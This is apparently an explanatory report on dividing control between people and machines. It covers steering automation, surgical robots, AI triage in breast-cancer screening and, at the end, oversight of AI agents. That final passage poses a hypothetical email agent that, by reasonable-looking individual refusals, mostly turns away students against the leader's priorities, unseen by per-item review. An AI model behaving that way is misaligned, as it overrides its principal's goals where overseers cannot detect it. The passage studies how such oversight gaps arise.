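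Suppose a box is lying in the road. The driver steers 4 degrees to the left, written as −4, and the machine steers 6 degrees to the right, written as +6. If a, the weight given to the machine's command, is 0.5, the result is 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 6 = +1, so the car turns slightly right while its driver is steering left. If a is 0.2, the result is 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 6 = −2, so the car turns left, but only half as sharply as the driver wants. If a is 0.4, the two commands cancel and the car drives straight into the box, although either swerve alone might have missed it.

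A driver who notices the problem can steer harder. But if a is 0.5 and the machine's input is still +6 degrees, the driver has to turn the wheel 14 degrees left to get the 4 degrees they wanted.

The driver may also not know why the car is responding oddly. Input mixing hides what the machine is doing unless the designers add feedback. If the software changes *a* during the drive, the driver has to get used to a different response from the wheel. Abbink and colleagues regard the machine as having final authority in such a system. That holds even when *a* is small, since the software does the mixing and the driver can't refuse the machine's share. They think input mixing may work where the automation is always reliable and the driver is unlikely to steer responsibly.

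### Pushing on the same wheel

Haptic control works through touch. The steering wheel stays connected to the road wheels, and a motor pushes it towards the angle the machine prefers. The push grows with the disagreement:

push = k · (machine's preferred angle − actual angle of the wheel)

The number k is the stiffness. Suppose it is 0.1 newton metres (N m, a unit of turning force) per degree. If the driver holds the wheel at −4 degrees and the machine's target is +6, the difference is 10 degrees, so the motor pushes to the right with a turning force of 1 N m. A driver who pushes back just as hard keeps the wheel at −4, and the car follows the wheel. A driver who is already steering close to the machine's target feels almost no force. If the driver lets go, the wheel turns towards +6.

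Two people carrying a table communicate in much the same way, since each can feel where the other wants to go and can resist. The driver can overrule the machine without switching it off, but this gets harder as the stiffness k increases. At ten times the stiffness, the driver would need 10 N m to hold the same difference in steering angle. A designer who chooses a very high k in practice gives control of the steering to the machine.

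The same idea works for speed. Adaptive cruise control takes over the accelerator to keep a set distance from the car in front. A haptic accelerator pedal uses the same sensors but turns the distance into a force under the driver's foot. Abbink and colleagues describe a trial in heavy traffic on expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul, in which drivers preferred the haptic pedal to both cruise control and driving unaided. Their main complaint about cruise control was having to switch it on and off repeatedly.

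Car makers differ on whether lane centring stays on when the driver steers. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) found that systems from Ford and Nissan stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, but those from Tesla and General Motors did not, which makes them closer to traded control.

Haptic control also has drawbacks. If the driver tries to change lanes while the system is steering to stay in the lane, the two push against each other, which drivers find unpleasant. When they agree, the force may be too faint for the driver to tell whether the system is on. De Winter and colleagues also report a simulator experiment in which people using haptic steering kept slightly closer to the middle of a narrow road, by a little over a centimetre on average, but drove at 113 km/h instead of 106. They seem to have offset some of the added safety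 by driving faster.

### Taking turns

Traded control, unlike haptic control, lets the driver let go of the wheel and think about something else. To do this safely, the car has to detect an approaching situation it can't handle early enough and warn the driver. The driver then needs time to regain awareness of the situation, which means seeing what is on the road, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. It must also be obvious at each moment whether the person or the car is driving.

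Researchers typically discuss warnings of 10 to 30 seconds. A car covers about 170 metres in ten seconds at 60 km/h and about 330 metres at 120 km/h, so it has to detect trouble that far ahead to give even a ten-second warning. This helps explain why the system Mercedes-Benz announced in 2021 let drivers read the news only on certain stretches of motorway and at speeds up to 60 km/h.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) focuses on the first seconds after a driver takes over from the automation, when the driver's state of mind is changing rapidly and the risk is higher. During those seconds, the driver is formally in control of the car but may not yet be able to drive it well.

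All of this assumes that the car can detect when it needs help. In a silent failure, the car misses the problem and so gives no warning. For example, it might fail to detect a motorcycle and carry on as if the road were clear. The only protection then is a driver who happens to be watching, and drivers have little reason to watch a system that has worked well for months. The better the automation usually performs, the worse the consequences when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

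In an experiment published in 2008, Flemisch and colleagues simulated a sensor failure just before a curve. Drivers who had been steering with haptic control stayed in their lane, while all those who had left the steering to the automation ran off the road.

### Is the driver still needed?

De Winter argues that haptic control would be pointless if the machine's guidance were always right, because drivers would add nothing by following it and would steer worse by resisting it. He raises this objection in a debate that he, Petermeijer and Abbink held in their lectures for about ten years before publishing it. He points out that haptic control most clearly improves lane keeping and car following, which machines already do better than people, so if better performance on these tasks were the goal, there would be no reason to involve a person.

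De Winter's best evidence comes from a simulator experiment on emergency steering, in which the machine sometimes steered correctly around a pedestrian and sometimes steered into oncoming traffic. He used the results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the machine were right in 99% of them. Full automation would result in 10 collisions, one for each emergency in which the machine was wrong. Haptic control would result in 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance, because some drivers would not steer well enough even when the machine guided them correctly.

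The calculation is sound, but it assumes the 99% figure. The same experiment found that automation caused more collisions than haptic control when the machine steered the wrong way or did nothing. De Winter argues that automation would still do better if it were right only 75% of the time. But his figures are for emergencies, in which people perform badly, so they are weak evidence about an ordinary curve where the sensors have failed and an attentive driver would have turned the wheel.

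On the other side, Abbink argues that nobody has built a car that can drive itself always and everywhere, and that drivers should have their hands on the wheel as long as the law holds them responsible for stepping in at any moment. He doesn't claim that people steer better than machines, and he agrees that traded control is better once a manufacturer trusts its system enough to accept responsibility while it is active. His position seems fair, because a company that says its car still needs a driver shouldn't design the car so that the driver has nothing to do.

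Petermeijer, who judged the debate, hypothesized that traded control suits simple, well-structured surroundings such as motorways, while haptic control suits moderately complex ones, where a driver's time to react can't be predicted. He thought the busiest city streets might be too complex even for haptic control and require manual driving. The boundaries between these uses have moved since 2022 as the software has improved.

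Some driving decisions also depend on what the driver wants, which sensors can't determine. A machine may be able to find the safest path past a lorry, but whether to overtake can depend on how much of a hurry the driver is in. People therefore have a lasting role in setting the car's goals. This role doesn't by itself require them to steer, since they can express such preferences by choosing a route or pressing a button.

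### A simulator test of both designs

Few studies have compared shared and traded control directly. George, Suryana and colleagues at Delft did so in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (May 2026), and also asked whether drivers felt they had meaningful control. They put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. Each person drove about 1.4 kilometres of country road nine times, once with no help, four times with haptic control and four times with traded control. The automated drives were in random order.

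The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and the participants had no pedals. They had to overtake slower vehicles by moving into the lane of oncoming traffic. In every automated drive, the car failed to detect one motorcyclist and steered into the rider's path, so the driver had to act to prevent a crash. The researchers had warned participants that the system might make such mistakes, but the car gave no alarm when it did.

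In the haptic mode, driver and machine could both turn the wheel at any time. In the traded mode, the machine stopped steering completely as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 N m of torque. If the driver's torque stayed below that level for more than a second, the machine gradually resumed steering. A driver who relaxed too soon could therefore return control to the system that had just made the mistake.

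The researchers measured danger by the shortest time to collision, meaning how long the car and the motorcycle had left before they would have hit each other on their current courses. Haptic control did better on this measure and on three others:

| Measure | Haptic control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction to the failure | Faster, by 1.33 standard deviations |
| Greatest force the driver used | Lower, by 0.57 standard deviations |
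| Shortest time to collision | Longer, by 0.35 standard deviations |
| Number of takeovers | Higher, by 1.37 standard deviations |

The researchers found no clear difference between the modes in how much driver and machine pushed against each other, how often drivers reversed their steering, how smoothly the car moved or how far it strayed from the machine's path. Reactions and takeovers are also not quite comparable between the modes. In the haptic mode, the researchers counted a takeover whenever driver and machine began to push in opposite directions, which can happen many times in one manoeuvre. In the traded mode, they counted one only when the driver's force switched the machine off.

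After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Most came from the four design properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed, and the rest covered safety and trust. Participants rated haptic control higher than the other mode for having enough control, understanding the car, working with it, safety and trust. The researchers treat these differences as exploratory because they had not predicted them and did not correct for making many comparisons. Ratings for feeling responsible were fairly high in both modes.

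The data confirmed only one of the links that the researchers had predicted between behavior and ratings. The more a driver and the machine pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions (a slope of −0.34, p = 0.001). But the car was following a prerecorded path and could not adapt to any driver. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel understood by tuning the forces on the wheel, without making the car any more responsive to their reasons.

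Contrary to the researchers' expectations, drivers who reacted later to the failure felt more in control (a slope of 0.24, p = 0.01). The researchers suggest that a later reaction requires a bigger correction, which people notice more. Complacency fits the results less well, because haptic control produced both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control. Whatever the cause, a driver's feeling of control is weak evidence of actual control.

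The responsibility ratings are consistent with this. The researchers had told participants that they were fully responsible, and the participants largely accepted this in both modes, although their ability to prevent a crash differed. In written answers, however, one person said they felt less responsible when the haptic wheel forced them into a movement, and others did when traded control left them with nothing to do or when the road was straight and dull.

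Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, holds that a person will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they constantly see the situation as potentially hazardous. If so, engineers have to choose between keeping people feeling responsible and letting them relax, which is much of the appeal of automation. George and colleagues warn that making drivers intervene more often could also make the car less safe.

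The study was small, and most of the participants were students or academics with little experience of automated cars. They knew they were not in real danger, and each finished within 90 minutes, so the study could not capture the carelessness that months of good performance can cause. The researchers deliberately kept both control modes basic, and a traded system with a proper alarm might have done better against failures it could detect. They also designed every emergency so that the human was right and the machine was wrong. This is a fair test of whether drivers can correct a machine, but it doesn't answer de Winter's question of how often they would wrongly overrule a good one.

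### What Tesla drivers report

Interviews with everyday users of such cars can fill some of these gaps. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and of a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, after excluding four interviews in German to avoid translation errors. Both systems required the driver to supervise at all times.

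To assess tracking, the researchers searched the transcripts for comments on four safety features. They then checked whether each feature had worked as Tesla described and whether the driver had felt safe with it. Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring met both standards in more than 80% of the relevant comments. One driver with no peripheral vision on the right side valued the display that showed cars in the blind spot.

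Emergency braking and collision warnings had a more mixed record. Some drivers credited them with preventing a crash, but others described "phantom braking", in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. Others said the car had failed to react to debris on the highway. One driver's display restarted about every three seconds and sounded a collision warning each time.

Whenever a feature failed to do what Tesla intended, it also disappointed the driver, but a feature could disappoint the driver even when it worked as Tesla intended. For example, a car could stay correctly in its lane and still pass so close to parked vehicles that the driver felt unsafe. That car tracked the manufacturer's reasons but not the driver's, and it would have passed a test based only on the manufacturer's specification.

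To assess tracing, the researchers looked at whether drivers stayed alert, kept their hands on the wheel, were ready to correct the car and accepted responsibility for it. Drivers followed the safety rules inconsistently, and their answers varied with their confidence and which of the two systems they were using. Lane keeping can evidently make drivers either less or more attentive. One driver, who trusted the software to keep the car in its lane, admitted paying less attention to the car's position, while another said the feature freed them to look further ahead for hazards.

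The percentages are shares of comments, not of drivers or journeys, so they do not show how often any feature fails. The researchers recruited mainly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, and Tesla had chosen who could test the newer software, partly by their safety scores. More careless or less enthusiastic drivers might have given different answers. The researchers also treat the driver as the responsible person on the basis of Tesla's instructions. But tracing also requires the driver to understand the car, and a driver can accept the blame without being able to predict when the car will brake for no reason.

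### Surgical robots

Surgeons work more slowly than drivers, have far more training and can often plan the whole task in advance. Surgical robots therefore use a wider range of control arrangements than cars do, from tools that only refine the surgeon's movements to machines that cut by themselves. Abbink and colleagues surveyed these arrangements in 2018.

The da Vinci system, one of the most commercially successful surgical robots, copies the movements of a surgeon who sits at a console. It filters out hand tremor and can scale movements down. At a scale of five to one, a 5-millimetre hand movement moves the instrument 1 millimetre. The surgeon still chooses every cut, and motion scaling fits the strict definition of shared control poorly because a device that shrinks movements could not perform the operation alone.

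Researchers have tried a form of input mixing for operations on a beating heart. The robot moves the instruments up and down with the heart, and the software adds the surgeon's movements to the robot's. The surgeon sees an image in which the heart appears to stand still. Hiding the machine's activity was a drawback in the car, but here it is intended, so that the surgeon doesn't feel every heartbeat. However, the surgeon gets no continuous signal of what the robot is doing, and so may be slow to notice if it loses track of the heart.

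In surgery, haptic control uses "virtual fixtures", which are boundaries or paths that exist only in software. With a forbidden region, the surgeon moves freely inside the permitted space and feels resistance when the tool starts to leave it. Path guidance is more active because the robot also pulls the tool towards a planned route, for example during stitching or when inserting an instrument through the nose. Becker and colleagues built a forbidden region for eye surgery that used live video from the microscope to stop the tool from going too deep into a membrane on the retina.

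In joint replacement, a surgeon can use either haptic control or supervision to cut a bone to fit an implant. With the RIO robotic arm, the surgeon moves the cutter by hand and feels resistance only when it begins to go outside the surgical plan. With ROBODOC, the surgeon uses a scan to choose the implant and its position, and the robot then mills the bone by itself while the surgeon watches and can stop it.

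Automation got this far in bone surgery because bone keeps its shape after a robot matches it to a scan, whereas soft tissue moves and stretches when touched. In 2018, robots that stitched soft tissue by themselves were still experimental.

Both bone systems depend on correctly matching the patient to the scan. If the match is off by 2 millimetres, ROBODOC will cut 2 millimetres from where it should, and the RIO arm will put its invisible wall in the wrong place. A surgeon holding the RIO's cutter has a better chance of noticing the error, but the wall feels just as firm when it is misplaced. Some navigation systems therefore draw an ellipse around the tool's position to show how uncertain it is, and Abbink and colleagues want haptic systems to convey their limits in a similar way. They also want developers to test how practising surgeons respond when the robot malfunctions, since laypeople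 in a simulation may respond differently.

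## Dividing decisions between a professional and an AI system

When a radiologist and an AI system both read an X-ray, the hospital must decide which of them reads it first, how much of the software's answer the radiologist sees, and whose answer counts. Breast cancer screening has produced some of the best evidence on these choices. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Radiologists are in short supply, so these programmes have a strong reason to have software do some of the reading.

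### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 work on underwater robots also included a ten-level scale of automation, which engineers still use. Suppose a mammogram shows a small shadow and somebody has to decide what to do about it. In the best-known version of the scale, the software could do any of the following:

1. It gives no help.
2. It lists every possible next step, such as an ultrasound scan, a biopsy or another X-ray in six months.
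3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one, say the ultrasound.
5. It books the ultrasound if the radiologist approves.
6. It books the ultrasound unless the radiologist objects within a set time.
7. It books the ultrasound and then informs the radiologist.
8. It books the ultrasound and informs the radiologist only if asked.
9. It books the ultrasound and informs the radiologist only if its own rules call for it.
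10. It decides and acts without involving the radiologist at all.

A human in the loop corresponds to level 5, and a human on the loop roughly to level 6.

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For the mammogram, gathering means taking the images and fetching the woman's earlier ones. Analysis means comparing them, marking the shadow and estimating the risk of cancer. Somebody then decides whether to recall her, and the clinic acts by sending a letter and booking the appointment.

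A hospital might automate information gathering and the letter almost completely, automate much of the analysis, and leave the decision to the radiologist. A single number for the whole process would hide these differences and how the early stages affect the later ones. The radiologist formally decides alone, but sees only the earlier images that the software fetched and probably looks first at the shadow it marked.

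Even giving each stage its own level does not describe the conditions in which the person works. The Cigna doctors were at level 5, and a doctor who reads the whole file before approving a refusal is at the same level.

Both schemes also describe one case at a time, whereas a screening programme handles many thousands. Software that chooses which mammograms get one reader and which get two can greatly influence the results without making a recommendation about any individual mammogram.

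### Who sees what, and when

In the simplest protocol, the professional sees the software's answer before forming a view. This saves time and can draw attention to something they would have missed. But the two judgements are no longer independent, so the professional may repeat the software's mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

A large German study called PRAIM used advice of this kind. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe software that tagged scans as "normal" when it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. Radiologists saw the tag in their worklist before they opened the images. The researchers acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias, since radiologists who expect a scan to be normal are less likely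 to recall a healthy woman.

In another protocol, the professional judges the case first and the AI system gives a second opinion. PRAIM also used this protocol for the most suspicious scans. The radiologist read the scan without help, and the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area only if the radiologist judged the scan clear. The radiologist could then change the decision or reject the alert. This keeps the initial judgement independent, but the professional still has to read every case in full.

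Whether AI should assess a patient before or after a specialist may depend on the patient's risk. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, report work by Dai and Singh, who concluded that AI should screen low-risk patients before a specialist sees them, to avoid unnecessary treatment. For high-risk patients, they concluded that AI should give a second opinion after the specialist, to avoid missed diagnoses. For patients in between, whose diagnosis was most uncertain, it was sometimes best to use no AI, which is a problem for hospitals that buy software mainly to help with their most doubtful cases.

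In a third protocol, the person and the AI system read each case separately, and other people settle disagreements through arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on past mammograms from about 45,600 women at two London screening centres. They kept the original first reader's decision, replaced the second reader with a Google system, and had pairs of specialists arbitrate. This was about as accurate as using two human readers. It halved the number of human readings, or cut it by 46% after accounting for scans the software could not handle.

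But arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, Warren and colleagues estimate the saving in reading time at 36% and 44%, respectively.

Arbitration also removed most of the AI system's advantage. Some women in the study developed symptoms of cancer between a clear screening and the next one. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI system together flagged 32% of these cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%. The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer or would develop it by the next screening. They had grounds for some of these decisions, because the software had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases that the researchers could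 check. The arbitrators also rejected most of the software's false alarms.

Hospitals can also add the AI system as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish-style arrangement from the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI result. Any scan with an AI risk score above a set threshold went to a joint meeting of radiologists, even if neither reader had flagged it. This keeps the two initial readings independent of the AI but does not reduce the amount radiologists have to read.

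Sorting by risk saves reading because the software scores every case and the score determines how many people look at it. Deferral goes further, because no person reads the cases the software decides. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a version for mammograms in which the software decides the cases it classifies with high confidence and refers the rest to a radiologist.

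### When to pass a case to a person

The rule for deferral compares two costs. The system should pass a case to the professional if

professional's expected loss + cost of their time < AI's expected loss

"Loss" is a number that measures how bad a mistake is, and the expected loss is the average loss over cases of that kind. If every mistake counts as 1, the expected loss is the chance of being wrong.

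Older systems passed a case to a person whenever the software's confidence fell below a fixed level. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that this rule ignores who receives the case. In their example, a program is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the program should answer despite its uncertainty. The program should pass cases on more readily when the doctor knows the illness well. They called their approach "learning to defer" and proved that the older rule is the special case in which the person's expected loss is always the same.

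To train such a system, engineers need past cases with both the correct answer and a professional's answer. Madras and colleagues trained a program to produce a prediction and a probability of passing the case to a person. They scored the combined result, counting the program's error on cases it kept and the person's error on cases it passed on. The program could therefore improve its score by learning where the person did better.

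Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a neater way to do this, by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. A program that sorts scans into "cancer" and "no cancer" gets a third option, and it divides its probability among all three. For each training case it pays a penalty:

penalty = −log P(correct answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log P(defer)

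The program can reduce the penalty by giving more probability to the correct answer. Giving more to "defer" also reduces it, but only when the expert was right.

For example, suppose that on a certain kind of scan the program's best answer is right 60% of the time and the expert is right 88% of the time. The penalty is lowest when the program gives its best answer a probability of 0.60 / 1.88, or about 0.32, and "defer" a probability of 0.88 / 1.88, or about 0.47. Because "defer" has the higher probability, the program passes the scan to the expert. If its best answer were right 95% of the time, that answer would get about 0.51, and the program would classify the scan itself. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising this penalty leads to the best possible rule, given enough data and a flexible enough program. This version doesn't account for the expert's time, but they showed where to add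 it.

They also explained why it helps to train the program and the deferral rule together. A simple program trained alone is fitted to do tolerably well on all patients. If training takes into account an expert who is excellent with one group of patients, the program can specialize in the others.

Both papers treat the professional's ability as fixed, but people get tired. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared about 83% of healthy scans early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that accounts for whether the expert's recent answers were right. It made better decisions than a standard system, although the experts in their tests were simulated. The system also needs feedback fairly soon on whether the expert was right. In breast screening,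 it can take two years to discover that a cleared scan contained a cancer, which is too late to adjust for a tired radiologist.

Other researchers have focused on the demands on the professional's time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets upper and lower limits on how much work the person gets. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), cases wait in a queue for the expert, so asking for help causes more delay when the queue is long. Most systems learn their rule once from old records, but *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that keeps learning who is good at what while staying within each one's capacity. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how researchers have extended the rule to choose among several experts.

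### A worked example

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 cases, of which 800 are routine and 200 are unusual. The AI system is right on 95% of the routine cases and 60% of the unusual ones. The professional is right on 88% of each kind.

| Who decides | Routine cases right | Unusual cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| Professional alone | 704 | 176 | 880 |
| Perfect sorting | 760 | 176 | 936 |
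| Imperfect sorting | 754 | 162 | 916 |

The AI system and the professional get the same number of cases right alone, but they make different mistakes. If the clinic could give every routine case to the AI system and every unusual case to the professional, it would get 56 more cases right than either would alone.

No clinic can sort perfectly, because cases do not arrive labeled as routine or unusual. In the last row, a quarter of the unusual cases stay with the AI system and a tenth of the routine ones go to the professional. The AI system gets 684 of its 720 routine cases right and 30 of its 50 unusual ones. The professional handles 230 cases and gets about 202 right. The total is about 916 correct decisions, about 20 fewer than with perfect sorting. About 14 of those 20 errors come from unusual cases that the AI system should have passed to the professional.

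Who should decide a case can also depend on how much the clinic values the professional's time. On an unusual case, the chance of a mistake falls from 40% to 12% when the professional decides, which is an average of 0.28 fewer mistakes per case. If the clinic values the time needed more than that reduction in mistakes, then under the rule it should leave even the unusual cases to the AI system.

### The MASAI trial

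The strongest evidence on sorting cases comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. A commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans they would read.

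The radiologists saw the risk score from the start. For the riskier scans, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologist had read the images once. The trial therefore combined sorting with advice before and after the radiologist's first reading. The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

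Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%. The recall rate was 2.1% with AI and 1.9% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The number of false alarms was almost the same, 772 with AI and 765 without. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

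Some small cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers doesn't by itself show that screening has improved. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, so the result shows that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, but not that it was better.

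Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless reported "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that screening caught a larger share of the cancers with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%). But that share counts every cancer found at screening, so it would also rise if the software only helped to find harmless ones. The extra cancers in MASAI do not look mostly harmless, since many were small invasive tumours and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

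MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with this software can safely do the work of two on most scans. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that software can safely clear scans alone. The radiologists also often disagreed with the software. It rated about 1% of scans as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them. Sixteen radiologists, most of them very experienced, read all the scans, which came from one make of X-ray machine. A clinic with less experienced staff might not get the same results.

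### The PRAIM study

PRAIM was larger and closer to everyday practice. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The radiologists chose for each scan whether to use a viewer with AI support, so the study was not randomised. A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists who read her scan used the viewer.

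The researchers had not foreseen that some radiologists would read the scans tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switch to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. The two groups therefore contained different kinds of scans. The researchers corrected for this statistically by giving the most weight to scans that were equally likely to end up in either group.

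After the correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The correction reversed the recall comparison, since the uncorrected rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 compared with 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method in several ways and got similar results, but a randomised trial would not have needed the correction. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

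The software alerted radiologists to 2,233 scans that they had judged clear. They changed their minds about 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Observational study |
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 with AI, 5.0 without | 6.7 with AI, 5.7 without (corrected) |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 21 with AI, 19 without | 37.4 with AI, 38.3 without (corrected) |
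| Workload | 44% fewer readings | Two readers for every scan; 57% fewer readings in a hypothetical version |

PRAIM did not reduce the number of readings. The 57% reduction was calculated by assuming that nobody read the scans tagged "normal". In that scenario, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Radiologists spent less time on the tagged scans, an average of 39 seconds compared with 67 for the rest.

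Several Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University. England launched a trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening in November 2026. It is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### How a good division goes wrong

A division that works well at first can fail when the cases change. Suppose that unusual cases at the invented clinic double to 400 and routine ones fall to 600. With the same rates of sorting error, the clinic now gets about 890 cases right instead of 916. The professional handles 360 cases instead of 230, and will probably have to hurry.

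The equipment can change as well as the patients. In the London study, less than 1% of the scans used to train the software came from Siemens machines, and on Siemens scans the AI arrangement caught fewer cancers than two people did. That group included only 35 women with cancer, so the difference could be due to chance. But Warren and colleagues also cite a case in which an upgrade to an X-ray maker's own software changed how well an AI system performed. A hospital could easily install such an upgrade without telling the people responsible for the AI system.

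Deferral also depends on the AI system giving a low probability to answers that are likely to be wrong. If it were equally confident about every unusual case in the clinic, it would keep all 200. The total would fall to about 874, which is worse than either the AI system or the professional alone. The professional could not correct these mistakes, because they would never see the cases.

PRAIM gives an idea of how often this might happen. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among about 155,000 scans that the software had tagged "normal". A health service might reasonably accept such a low rate in return for the 204 cancers that the alerts helped to find. However, the 20 include only the cancers that a radiologist noticed despite the tag. Both the software and the radiologists would have missed some others, which would be found only later.

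The professional's work also gets harder when the AI system takes the easy cases. The example assumes the professional is still right on 88% of the cases passed to them. If a day of only difficult cases reduced that to below about 72%, the clinic would do worse than if it had left everything to the AI system. The workload also falls by less than the number of cases. In PRAIM, the typical reading time was 16 seconds for a scan tagged "normal" and 99 seconds for one the software rated highly suspicious. Cutting staff in proportion to the number of readings would therefore leave too few people to read the remaining scans.

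Finally, somebody has to choose the threshold at which the AI system passes a case to a professional, and that choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that 3% of a group of scans contain cancer, and that the software would clear them all. A radiologist would miss a third of those cancers and wrongly recall 4% of the healthy women. If every mistake counts equally, the software's expected loss is 0.03 and the radiologist's is about 0.05, so the software should keep the scans. If a missed cancer counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, the same error rates give an expected loss of 0.60 for the software and about 0.24 for the radiologist, so the scans should go to the radiologist unless the radiologist's time is very expensive.

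A threshold's effect can also differ from what its designers intended. Transpara's makers had calibrated it to give about a tenth of scans the highest score, but in MASAI only 7.2% of scans got that score and went to two radiologists. In the London study, the research team agreed in advance on rules for setting the threshold that balanced missed cancers, false alarms and the number of arbitrations. Warren and colleagues expect a screening centre's staff to agree to the threshold in real use. The tracing condition requires at least one of those people to understand what the threshold does and to expect to answer for cancers in the scans it leaves unread. A hospital that keeps the supplier's default setting may have no such person.

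## Supervising AI agents that act without step-by-step approval

In breast screening, every mammogram is a separate case, so a hospital can decide in advance who reads it. Much of the work people now give to AI agents is harder to divide this way. An agent that manages someone's inbox or repairs a program takes hundreds of small steps, and few of them look important enough to pass to a person.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (September 2026), Kevin Baum, Maximilian Kiener, Markus Langer and Johann Laux proposed a way to supervise such agents. Their main example is an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group, who hears from students, collaborators, journalists and administrators. The agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It deals with dozens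 of items an hour.

### Why the usual checks fail

If the research leader had to approve each action, she would either lose much of the benefit of having the agent or approve actions without reading them. Suppose the agent handles 40 items an hour in a 40-hour week, or 1,600 items. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take her more than 13 hours. At the Cigna doctors' average of 1.2 seconds, she would finish in about half an hour.

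Reading every item carefully might not help either. Baum and colleagues imagine that the agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting for the leader, such as a full calendar or a marginal topic. Over a week, though, it mostly turns away students, because they tend to ask at short notice, when she already has commitments to journalists and collaborators. She considers mentoring central to her job and would object to this pattern, but she could not see it from any single refusal.

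Or she could leave the agent alone and look at the totals every Friday. Some invented figures show what she might miss:

| Meeting requests from | Received | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 14 |
| Journalists | 15 | 3 |
| Collaborators | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 22 |

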